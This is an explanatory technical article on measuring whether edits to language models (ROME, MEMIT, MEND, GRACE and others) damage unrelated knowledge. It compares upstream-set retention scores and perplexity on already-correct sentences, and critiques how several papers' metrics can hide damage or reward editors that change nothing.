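# Measuring whether a model edit harms unrelated knowledge: upstream test sets and perplexity on text the model already got right

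## What a model edit is and why its side effects need their own test

A model edit is a targeted change to a trained language model, a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The edit alters a few of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, or attaches a new component, so that the model gives a new output on chosen inputs and its old output on all others. People edit models mostly to avoid the cost of retraining. Facts go out of date and models make mistakes, and fully retraining a model to fix a handful of them makes little sense. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of LLaMA at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and over $2.4 million.

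An edit can install the right new answer and still damage answers that nobody asked to change. To check for this damage, researchers score the model again on held-out examples from its original task or training data, or measure how well it still predicts sentences that it handled correctly before the edit.

### The scope of an edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might assign a higher probability to "Theresa May" than to "Boris Johnson" when asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" The edit pairs that question, the edited prompt, with the answer "Boris Johnson".

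An edit should also change the model's answers to related inputs. The simple cases are rephrasings, such as "Who is the UK PM?" *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) adds questions that take a step of reasoning, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" or a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May is the UK PM. The paper defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects.

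Inputs outside the scope should keep their old outputs. "What team does Messi play for?" is an easy case because it has nothing to do with British politics. "Who was the UK prime minister in 2017?" is harder because it shares most of its words with the edited prompt, but its answer is still Theresa May.

The 2021 paper also gives the usual names for success on each kind of input. An edit is reliable if the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, general if the model also does so on related inputs, and local if outputs on unrelated inputs don't change. Many papers call locality "specificity".

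It is not always obvious where an edit's scope ends. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, follow the consequences of an edit up to two steps away from its subject or object. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the answer to a question about the professions of Prince's siblings should change. The answer to who his mother is should stay the same, and so should the fact that Tyka Nelson is his sister. The three editing methods they tested often failed to carry such consequences through. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on how edits work inside the model, reports similar failures in current methods and adds that they distort unrelated facts as well as related ones. Near the edge of an edit's scope, people can disagree about whether a changed answer is a side effect or a correct consequence. This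 is one reason to measure damage on material that has no connection with the edit, where that disagreement doesn't arise.

### How editors make the change

The oldest method is fine-tuning (FT), which continues training the model on the new example until it produces the new answer. With a single example the model tends to overfit, which harms both locality and generality. Mixing in the original training data helps locality, but it requires access to that data, and in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments the edits still did not generalise.

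Their alternative, MEND, trains small auxiliary networks to edit the model. These networks take the fine-tuning gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the new answer more likely, and turn it into a more targeted update. They are trained beforehand on a set of practice edits, using a loss that rewards the new answer on a related input and penalises any shift in the model's output distribution on an unrelated one. MEND therefore trains directly for locality, at least on inputs like those in its practice set.

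*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduces ROME, which calculates a change to one weight matrix in a middle layer. ROME treats this matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is a vector that represents the subject (the UK, say), and the value is a vector that encodes information about that subject. ROME computes the key, searches for a value that makes the model output the new answer, and then solves for a matrix that maps the key to that value while changing other stored pairs as little as possible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) extends this method to edit thousands of facts in one calculation. The extended method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J).

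The last family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged. GRACE, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, adds a codebook at one layer. Each entry holds the internal activation that a faulty input produced, a learned replacement for the layer's output, and a radius. If a later input's activation falls within the radius of a stored one, the model uses the replacement; otherwise it runs as before. Hartvigsen and colleagues compare GRACE with other methods, including Defer, which they adapted from SERAC, an earlier design by Mitchell and colleagues (2022). In SERAC, a classifier decides whether an input falls within the scope of a stored edit, and a separate small model answers if it does.

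### Why one edit can disturb unrelated outputs

A weight matrix does not hold each fact in its own compartment. Every fact that passes through the matrix uses the same numbers, so a change made for one of them can reach the others. For ROME-type edits it is possible to write down by how much. Let $W$ be the matrix before the edit, $k_e$ the key of the edited fact and $v_e$ its new value. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the interference with other stored facts. After one edit, the matrix no longer returns $Wk_j$ for some other fact $j$ with key $k_j$, but

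$$Wk_j + p(k_e,k_j)\,(v_e - Wk_e), \qquad p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}.$$

Here $C$ is a matrix that records how keys vary and co-vary across stored knowledge. The bracket is the change that the edit makes to its target, and $p$ is the overlap between the two keys. The other fact is unchanged if $p = 0$, but receives a twentieth of the change meant for the prime minister if $p = 0.05$.

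Overlap is hard to avoid because a model stores more facts than its layers have dimensions, so each fact cannot have its own direction. Hu and colleagues measured $p$ in model families from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and found overlap in every layer they examined. Most values were close to zero, with a heavy tail of larger ones, and keys were further apart in larger models. The algebra covers only one layer, and the rest of the network determines whether a shifted value changes the output word, so the outputs themselves have to be tested.

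Success on the edited prompt doesn't show whether an edit has side effects, because $p$ equals 1 for the edited fact by construction, whatever its overlap with other facts. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) compares editors on GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts to insert, such as the Louvre being in Rome. Fine-tuning and ROME succeeded on nearly the same share of edited prompts (99.25% and 99.35%), but their locality scores were 77.56 and 95.91.

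Locality alone would mislead in the other direction, since an unedited model scores a perfect 100. In the same comparison, GRACE scored 98.59 on locality but only 3.77 on generality, because its edits hardly applied beyond the exact prompt. Methods that add components to a model can still have side effects. With a wide radius, GRACE applies edits to unrelated inputs, and a classifier like SERAC's can mistake an unrelated question for one that an edit covers.

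### Accuracy, token probability and perplexity

Accuracy is the share of test items that the model answers correctly. It suits questions and classification tasks, where an answer is right or wrong. It is less suited to running text, so researchers use token probabilities instead. At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Researchers look at the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next.

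Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a whole text. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, and one that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at each step would have a perplexity of 10.

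Suppose the unedited model gives the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. If an edit to an unrelated fact cuts the second probability to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, the product falls to 1/1,600 and the perplexity rises to 6.32. Damage to one token has more than doubled the perplexity. Accuracy could easily miss this damage, because if the second token was not the model's top choice before the edit, the model's prediction is counted as wrong both before and after.

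### Many edits in a row

A model may need repeated edits because facts keep changing. Britain changed prime minister three times between September 2022 and July 2024, so a single edit to the running example would soon have been out of date. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, applies each new edit to the already edited model. Batch editing applies a whole set of edits to the original model in one calculation.

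In the formula above, each further edit adds another interference term to every other fact. Hu and colleagues argue that the total interference grows linearly with the number of edits. This may overstate the growth in general, because the overlaps they measured centre on zero, so some of the shifts should cancel. But they never cancel exactly, and harm too small to detect after one edit may be obvious after a thousand.

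In experiments, the harm to unrelated knowledge depends greatly on whether edits are applied all at once or one by one. Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J and then checked its accuracy on unrelated facts. The unedited model scored 27.0%. It scored 26.6% after MEMIT applied all the edits at once, and 0.9% after ROME applied them one by one. Part of MEMIT's advantage came from the batching. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used MEMIT to apply 2,000 examples from CounterFact one at a time, and its score on neighbouring facts also declined continuously.

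Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, offer an explanation in terms of how far the weights can drift. They prove worst-case bounds on the size of the edited matrix:

- If each update ignores earlier edits, as in plain MEMIT, the bound grows linearly with the number of edits.
- If each update also protects earlier edits, the bound grows with the logarithm of that number.
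- If each update reproduces what a single batch calculation would have given, the bound stays constant.

MEMIT and its successor AlphaEdit both failed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 sequential edits, even though AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that should leave stored facts untouched. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. The paper's own batch-equivalent method also degraded. With Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, its success rate fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, a relative loss of 8%. Over the same range, its locality score fell from 11.3 to 8.8, a relative loss of 22%.

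A long sequence of edits therefore calls for testing the final model, and preferably intermediate versions too. Hartvigsen and colleagues score retention of original abilities and of earlier edits separately, since a model can lose either and keep the other.

### Editing research in 2025 and 2026

Edit sequences have become much longer. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B and found that, with existing methods, the model began to lose both general and previously edited knowledge after about 5,000. In *ULTRAEDIT*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran their own method for a million edits. Test sets have also become larger and more realistic. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 506,035 question-answer pairs from actual changes to the Wikidata knowledge base. They found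 that looking facts up in an external store, or combining continual fine-tuning with weight merging, could outperform dedicated editing methods on those methods' own criteria.

The models tested have changed less. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests nine recent editors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) still includes GPT2-XL and GPT-J alongside two Llama models, and drops a DeepSeek model because the editors performed poorly on it. Most of the evidence on side effects thus comes from open models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It may not carry over to much larger models, since Hu and colleagues saw smaller overlaps in bigger ones.

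*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports that, over long sequences of edits, existing editors often overfit to the target prompts and significantly degrade the general abilities the model had before. Checks for such damage now tend to combine several measures. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies edits that stop a model from reciting memorised text, examines other contexts that need the same target tokens, shifts in the next-token distribution on random contexts, likelihood on Wikipedia text, and benchmark performance. It also tests whether harm accumulates by applying the same 100 edits to OLMo-7B in three different orders and repeating the benchmark tests after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits.

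## The upstream set: what is held out and how retention is scored

The simplest way to look for damage is to compare the model's scores on the same test before and after the edit. If a developer trained a question-answering model on a public collection of questions and then edited its answer about the British prime minister, the test, called the upstream set, would be a sample of other questions from that collection.

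Since 2020, researchers have scored this comparison in several ways, and some kinds of damage show up in one score but not in another.

### From drawdown to the test retention rate

Drawdown comes from Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, who worked mostly with image classifiers. They defined locality by counting changed predictions. Take a control set $X_c$ of inputs unrelated to the edit. The editor should minimise the share of them on which the edited model $f_e$ and the original model $f_0$ disagree:

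$$\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\mathbf{1}\left[f_e(x)\neq f_0(x)\right].$$

In the experiments they measured something looser. They took the model's error rate on the whole test set before and after an edit, and averaged the absolute difference over $E$ separate edits:

$$\mathrm{DD}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left|\mathrm{err}(f_e)-\mathrm{err}(f_0)\right|.$$

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The unedited classifier had an error rate of 6.3%. Each of 1,000 separate edits forced a random label onto one test image. With plain gradient descent, the drawdown was 3.8 percentage points, so relabelling a single image typically shifted the error rate by more than half its starting value. Applying a different optimiser to one block of layers reduced the drawdown to 1.77 points, and training the network in advance to take edits well reduced it to 0.86.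 In the ordinary classifier, most of the damage fell on images of the same class as the edited one, which an average over the whole test set does not show.

Mitchell and colleagues, in the paper that introduced MEND, kept the term "drawdown" but dropped the absolute value, defining it as the fall in accuracy, or the rise in perplexity, from the base model to the edited one. For their larger models, they took test items from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. They chose these over the datasets that supplied the edits because they were closer to what the base models had learned from. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, an edit by fine-tuning raised perplexity by 0.125, compared with 0.031 for an edit by MEND.

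Their results for T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, are harder to interpret. Every editor, including plain fine-tuning, had a drawdown below 0.001. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the T5 models had not finished learning to answer questions, so each edit also gave them a little extra training. If so, the near-zero drawdown could reflect some harm offset by improvement from that training.

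Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, came to the problem from the repair of deployed models. They trained BART-base, a small text-to-text model, on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They then sent it 100 batches of 64 questions, drawn more and more from other datasets, and corrected its errors after each batch. Upstream knowledge retention is the accuracy of the current model $f_t$ on the upstream data $D$:

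$$\mathrm{UKR}(t)=\mathrm{Acc}(f_t,D).$$

This score is an absolute level, so it can be interpreted only by comparing it with the untouched model's score, which was 80.27%. Lin and colleagues reported both the average over the stream and the final value. For plain fine-tuning, these were 72.05% and 66.21%, so the damage grew as corrections accumulated.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, turned the level into a ratio. Their editor adds a neuron to the model's last feed-forward layer for each mistake. After the final edit $T$, they divide the number of upstream items the edited model gets right by the number the original model got right:

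$$\mathrm{TestR}=\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}}}\mathbf{1}[f_T(x)=y]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}}}\mathbf{1}[f_0(x)=y]}.$$

They calculate this test retain rate on unseen data, and a training retain rate (TrainR) in the same way on 10,000 examples from the model's own training data. TrainR measures whether the model still knows what it learned, while the test retain rate measures whether it can still handle new inputs. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to mark as true or false, the unedited classifier got 94.1% of the training sample right but only 76.9% of the test set.

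A ratio makes models with different starting accuracies easier to compare, but the ratio a model would get by guessing depends on the task. After roughly 60 edits on FEVER, MEND had a test retain rate of 0.652. Multiplying that by the starting accuracy of 76.9% gives an accuracy of 50%, which is what guessing would achieve on a two-way task. Without this conversion, a reader could take 0.652 to mean that the model kept two-thirds of its ability.

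For GRACE, Hartvigsen and colleagues went back to a level. Their test retention rate (TRR) is the edited model's average score on $N$ items from its original test set:

$$\mathrm{TRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m\left(f(x_i),y_i\right).$$

Here $m$ is accuracy for classification, perplexity for text generation, and F1 for question answering, where F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the correct one. The paper states a stricter aim for editing, which is that the edited model should retain its behaviour on its training data, with $f(x_i)=f_0(x_i)$ for every training input. But the formula compares $f(x_i)$ with the label $y_i$ rather than with the old output $f_0(x_i)$. Sinitsin and colleagues' earlier definition and measurement differed in the same way.

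### The same edit under each score

Suppose the upstream set has 1,000 questions and the unedited model answers 720 of them correctly. After the edit, it gets 30 of those 720 wrong but 30 of the other 280 right, so the total is still 720.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Drawdown, in either version | 0 |
| Upstream knowledge retention | 72.0%, as before |
| Test retain rate | 1.0 |
| Test retention rate (TRR), using accuracy | 0.72, as before |
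| Share of answers that changed | at least 6.0% |
| Share of known answers lost | 4.2% |

Every score based on labels shows no damage, yet the model has lost 30 of the 720 answers it knew, or 4.2%. Counting changed answers does show an effect of at least 6.0%, because 60 questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The figure could be higher, since the model may have switched from one wrong answer to another on some of the 250 questions it got wrong both times.

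Scoring against labels can still be justified. If an edited model gets 30 more questions right, it has not been harmed on those questions, but a strict count of changed answers would treat the improvement as a fault. A user who cares only about how often the model is right may accept 30 new correct answers in exchange for 30 lost ones. The exchange is less acceptable if people had come to rely on the lost answers. The share of known answers lost measures these losses directly, and computing it takes no extra work if the researchers keep their results question by question.

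The example is artificially neat, but gains on the upstream set do occur. In the FEVER experiment of Huang and colleagues, one baseline fine-tuned the whole model with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original. Its test retain rate was 1.011, so the edited model did better on unseen claims than the original had. The original got about 8,030 of the 10,444 test claims right, so this ratio means a net gain of about 88. At least that many claims must be newly correct, but the ratio doesn't show how many old answers the model lost. The same baseline still gave the corrected answer on only 49% of its past edits.

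### Keeping the upstream set away from the editor

The upstream set may contain examples that the model saw in training, and Huang and colleagues deliberately test on such examples. But the editor must not have used them. Many editors adjust each edit until the model's behaviour holds steady on a chosen set of examples. If researchers then test on the same set, a high score shows that the editor protected those examples, but it is little evidence that the rest of the model's knowledge is intact.

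The replay methods tested by Lin and colleagues show the difficulty, because by the paper's definitions the replay memory for upstream knowledge is $D$ itself, the same data that supplies the test. Replay mixes old examples into each round of corrections so that the model keeps training on them. One variant, MaxLoss, makes a trial update and then trains on the stored examples where the updated model does worst. With the largest pool of candidates, it finished at 80.66% on the upstream data, slightly above the original model's 80.27% and more than 14 points above plain fine-tuning.

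Replaying 32 examples per round for 100 rounds covers at most 3,200 of SQuAD's roughly 87,000 training questions. But MaxLoss selects questions the model is getting wrong, so even a small overlap with the test set could explain a rise of 0.39 points. Replay very probably does reduce forgetting, given the size of the gap between it and plain fine-tuning. Showing that the model ended up better than it started would require testing it on questions that were never available for replay.

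For a fair comparison, editors also need the same access to old data. Two methods that penalised changes to the weights finished at 71.09% and 68.55%, well below replay, but neither had access to upstream examples. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this kind of advantage in one of their baselines, which adds a KL penalty to fine-tuning. They labelled it an "oracle" because it needs the training set at the moment of the edit.

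Huang and colleagues first set aside the 10,000 training examples for the retain rate, then drew 40,000 memory examples from the remaining training data. Their editor trains each new neuron to stay inactive on those memories. On zsRE, the question-answering dataset, training the neurons without the memories cut the training retain rate from 0.997 to 0.069 and the test retain rate from 0.996 to 0.154. Because the scored examples were separate from the memories, the high scores show that protection extended to examples the editor had not used. Those examples still came from the same dataset as the memories, so the result does not establish that protection would extend to a different kind of text.

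The upstream set can also influence the choice of editor settings. Sinitsin and colleagues tried editing several parts of the network and, for each optimiser, reported the part with the smallest drawdown. Picking the best of several results makes it look a little better than it would on fresh data. Lin and colleagues chose their settings on 32 streams of questions and reported results on eight others. This avoids the bias for the streams, but not for the upstream data.

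### GRACE on trivia questions and court documents

Hartvigsen and colleagues applied the TRR in three experiments, one of which, on machine-written biographies, uses perplexity. The other two use labels.

In the first, they edited a 60-million-parameter T5 model that had learned to answer questions from NQ. The edits were 1,000 zsRE questions, covering 200 facts in five wordings each, and the upstream set was 1,000 random NQ questions. In the second, they edited a 110-million-parameter BERT classifier that they had trained on cases up to 1982 to sort United States Supreme Court documents by topic. The upstream set was 914 documents from 1982 to 1991, and the edits came from later cases. Because an edit happens only when the model makes a mistake, the number of court edits varied by method, from 381 for GRACE to 780 for a memory network. The edit retention rate (ERR) is the final model's average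 score on all the edits made so far.

| Method | Questions: TRR | Questions: ERR | Court documents: TRR | Court documents: ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.99 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| MEND | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Defer | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

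In both experiments, GRACE best balanced keeping the edits with preserving the model's original ability. On the questions, it kept nearly all the edits while TRR fell by 0.03. Retraining on past edits kept slightly more of the edits but lost most of the model's original ability. MEND did badly on both measures, but it didn't have the practice edits and upstream data that it normally trains on.

The court documents are a less clean test of harm. GRACE's TRR fell from 0.99 to 0.81, much further than on the questions, but part of that drop may not be damage. Hartvigsen and colleagues had altered the training labels so that later cases would require edits. They merged "First Amendment" and "Due Process" into "Civil Rights", and "Unions" into "Economic Activity". The edits used the original labels, so a model trained to label free-speech cases "Civil Rights" could be edited to label one "First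 Amendment". The upstream documents seem to use the merged labels, because the unedited model could hardly have scored 0.99 on them otherwise. If so, a model that learned the distinction from the edits and applied it to older free-speech cases would be marked wrong.

It is also unclear to what extent this upstream set was held out, because the paper describes the 0.99 as accuracy on the training set in one place and on validation data in another. If it is training accuracy, the score reflects memory of particular documents more than skill at classifying new ones.

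Scores of this kind can't be compared directly across papers. Mitchell and colleagues put the accuracy of a T5-small model trained on NQ at about 25%, while Hartvigsen and colleagues start from an F1 of 0.72 for a model of the same size and training. F1 gives partial credit, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A TRR is therefore not much use without the unedited model's score from the same set-up.

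### An editor that does nothing

Defer has the highest TRR in the question-answering experiment, and the reason is in the next column. Its scores of 0.72 and 0.31 are exactly those of the unedited model. Defer decides for each input whether to use the original network or a small added one, and after 1,000 edits it was evidently leaving everything to the original. (The paper's discussion assigns Defer's top TRR to the court documents, but its results table shows it on the questions.)

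The TRR thus has the same weakness as locality scores, which is that an unedited model gets a perfect score. Averaging retention with edit success does not fully correct this, since an unedited model would still average 0.52 on the questions, twice MEND's 0.26.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, ran a similar comparison on larger models. WISE stores edits in a copy of one of the model's weight matrices and sends an input to the copy only if it seems to concern an edit. Their locality score does compare old and new outputs. Each of the $T$ edits comes with one unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$, and the score is the share of these on which the final model gives the same output as the unedited one:

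$$\mathrm{Loc}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f_T(x^t_{\text{loc}})=f_0(x^t_{\text{loc}})\right].$$

This would detect the 30 lost answers in the example above, but not an editor that changes nothing. After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, with NQ questions as the unrelated inputs, GRACE scored 1.00 for locality and 0.93 for reliability, but only 0.08 for generalization. It also generalized poorly on GPT2-XL. WISE scored 1.00 for locality, 0.77 for reliability and 0.72 for generalization.

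GRACE's generalization score of 0.08 is also odd. The unedited LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.36 on the edited questions, and there is no obvious reason for it to do much worse on rephrasings of them. If GRACE had simply ignored the rephrasings, its score should have stayed near 0.36, as it did after a single edit. Many rephrasings may have triggered the stored answer to some other edit. A sample of NQ questions would miss this side effect because they are too different from the edited questions.

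The paper scores each editor by averaging its reliability, generalization and locality. If the untouched model scores 0.36 on rephrasings as well, its average is 0.57. After 1,000 edits, six of the nine editors in the comparison scored lower than that, including ROME (0.01) and fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to important weights (0.51).

The same thing happens in later work. In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) tested Defer with 1,000 zsRE edits on Mistral-7B. Defer had a locality of 1.00 but a reliability of 0.40, close to the 0.39 that the WISE experiments reported for the unedited model. Wang and colleagues, who tested HiEdit with 8,000 edits made one at a time, found that the other methods with high specificity on CounterFact scored well because they failed to make the edits.

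Lin and colleagues included the untouched model in their results as a baseline, to show whether each editing method improves on leaving the model alone, and by how much. The untouched model keeps all its upstream knowledge but fixes none of the errors. The overall score averages upstream retention with three measures of performance on the stream. At the end of the stream, the untouched model scores 45.77 and plain fine-tuning scores 61.58.

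### When the training data is secret

The early experiments mostly used models whose training data anyone could download. For most current models, the data is either unpublished or too large to download. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues write that a predefined set of samples irrelevant to the edits must be used in place of the original data.

Some stand-ins are closer to the training data than others. In the WISE experiments, the unrelated inputs for GPT-J came from the Pile, its actual training corpus. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, they came from NQ or from RedPajama, an open imitation of the first LLaMA's training corpus. Only the developers can check how closely these match the real data. The mismatch matters less for a score that compares outputs before and after the edit than for one that uses labels. The comparison needs no correct answers, so researchers can run it on any text, including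 text the model often gets wrong. The stand-in may still leave out whole areas of the model's knowledge, and damage in those areas would go unnoticed.

Many papers from 2026 measure retention on standard benchmarks instead of the training distribution. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tracks F1 on tasks in the style of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while applying all 20,877 edits in CounterFact. With four earlier editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, F1 fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. The paper's own method lasted the whole sequence, although its score declined noticeably on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A score near zero is worse than guessing, and it is possible because a general language model can stop giving usable answers. A classifier like the one in the FEVER experiment must always return one of its labels,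 so its score falls only to about chance.

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) uses a wider selection on Llama3-8B: five GLUE tasks, the MMLU exam questions, GSM8K for arithmetic reasoning, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. It repeats the tests at several points during 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit held up well early on and dropped later, so a test after the first few batches would have missed the decline. Liu and colleagues chart the general ability of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over 10,000 edits with a single GLUE task, SST, which tests whether a model can classify the sentiment of a text.

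These benchmarks test skills more than they sample knowledge. A model could forget several per cent of the less common facts it knew and still judge the sentiment of a film review correctly. That may be why recent papers often include a second test as well. Jung and colleagues list locality and general capabilities as separate criteria for lifelong editing. *HoReN* (2026) follows the pattern of pairing each edit with one unrelated query, and requires the model to answer all of these queries after the final edit as the unedited model did.

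*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) instead defines specificity by comparing the model before and after each step. This is sensible for a single update, but it can understate the damage from a long sequence. If each step changed a random 0.1% of the answers, every comparison would show 99.9% of them unchanged, but after 1,000 steps about 63% would have changed at least once.

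## Perplexity on sentences the model already got right

An upstream set samples everything a model learned from, so few of its items resemble any particular edit. Damage limited to text that resembles the edits can therefore leave the upstream score almost unchanged. In their third GRACE experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues added a second test on the already-correct set, which contains sentences that resemble the edits but need no correction. The edited model's perplexity on this set is called the accurate retention rate (ARR), although it is not a rate. Lower values are better.

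### From false biographies to edits

The sentences come from SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 project on detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by language models. Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style biographies and labelled each sentence for accuracy. Hartvigsen and colleagues turned the inaccurate sentences into 1,392 edits and kept the accurate ones as the set the model already got right.

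The prompt for each edit is everything GPT-3 wrote before the false sentence, and the target is the sentence at the same position in the real Wikipedia entry. For example, if GPT-3's third sentence about Bon Jovi is false, the model should learn to produce Wikipedia's third sentence after GPT-3's first two.

These edits are much longer than those in earlier work, which Hartvigsen and colleagues say used prompts and targets of about ten tokens each. When Wang and colleagues reused the data for WISE, they measured lengths from 17 to 390 tokens. A target may also fit its prompt badly, because GPT-3 and Wikipedia may present the facts of a person's life in different orders.

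The two sets partly overlap. If GPT-3's first two sentences about Bon Jovi are accurate, they belong to the already-correct set, but they are also the prompt for the edit to the third sentence. The editor's input therefore includes some of the test sentences during editing, at least as context.

The paper gives the size of the already-correct set as 592 in its main text and 516 in an appendix, and later papers repeat the inconsistency. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 592, while *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives 516. *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2024) gives both, but uses 516 for the number of sentences scored. The smaller number is probably right, because it appears where papers describe the data in detail.

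### A model trained to be right

Hartvigsen and colleagues would ideally have edited GPT-3, which made the mistakes, but it was proprietary and too large, so they used GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL assigned low probability to all the biographies, including the accurate sentences, so at first none of them counted as text it "already got right".

They solved this by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on the accurate sentences, mixed with 200 random sentences from OpenWebText. The resulting model had a perplexity of 8.7 on the already-correct set and 132.7 on the edit targets. On the upstream set, the first 1,000 sentences of OpenWebText, its perplexity was 15.98, about the same as the original model's.

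ARR in this experiment thus measures perplexity on text that the model had just been trained on. The starting value of 8.7 reflects both a general skill at writing such biographies and memory of these particular sentences, so a rise in ARR doesn't show which one an edit damaged. Keeping some accurate sentences out of the fine-tuning would have separated the two. Huang and colleagues did this for their classifiers, with one retain rate on training examples, the equivalent of ARR here, and another on unseen examples.

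The model had trained on one group of sentences and not on the other, so the gap between 8.7 and 132.7 may not reflect the difference between what it knew and what it had wrong. A true sentence about the same people might also have scored badly if it was missing from the fine-tuning data.

### Results after 1,392 edits

Hartvigsen and colleagues applied the edits one at a time and then scored the final model on all three sets. The table shows perplexities, with the ratio to the starting value in brackets.

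| Method | Upstream text (TRR) | Edited sentences (ERR) | Already-correct sentences (ARR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,449.3 (90.7) | 28.14 (0.21) | 107.76 (12.4) |
| MEND | 1,369.8 (85.7) | 1,754.9 (13.2) | 2,902.5 (334) |
| Defer | 8,183.7 (512) | 133.3 (1.00) | 10.04 (1.15) |
| ROME | 30.28 (1.89) | 103.82 (0.78) | 14.02 (1.61) |
| Memory network | 25.47 (1.59) | 79.30 (0.60) | 10.07 (1.16) |
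| GRACE | 15.84 (0.99) | 7.14 (0.05) | 10.00 (1.15) |

Fine-tuning learned the edits fairly well but badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Adding a penalty on changes to important weights did not help, and periodic retraining on past edits raised upstream perplexity 150-fold. MEND, again used without the practice edits it normally trains on, made even the edited sentences less likely than before. The memory network is a variant of GRACE that blends 50 learned memories instead of looking up one entry. Both it and ROME did far less harm, but they also learned much less.

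GRACE is the only method in the table that made the edits and preserved the model's performance on the upstream text. It needed 1,341 codebook entries for 1,392 edits because almost every target was a different sentence.

For six of the eight editors in the full comparison, perplexity rose by a larger factor on web text than on the accurate biography sentences, even though the biography sentences were closer to the edits. With fine-tuning, this is probably because training on 1,392 sentences from Wikipedia biographies also trains the model to write biographies, which would offset some of the damage on the accurate sentences but not on web text. With MEND, perplexity rose more on the accurate sentences (334-fold) than on web text (86-fold).

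In the ARR column, Defer, the memory network and GRACE also finished at nearly the same perplexity: 10.04, 10.07 and 10.00. All three leave the original weights alone, but they work quite differently, so equal damage would be a strange coincidence. It seems more likely that the unedited model scored about 10 on the sentences used for this column, and that none of the three did measurable harm there. The set is reported at two different sizes, so the baseline may have been measured on different sentences. If this guess is right, the true ratios are close to 1.00, and GRACE's apparent 15% loss comes from the mismatch.

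### Why Defer passed one test and failed the other

Judged by ARR alone, Defer is as safe as GRACE. Its upstream perplexity, however, rose 512-fold to 8,183.7, the worst result of any editor. (The score is an average over sentences, so a minority of very bad ones may account for much of it.)

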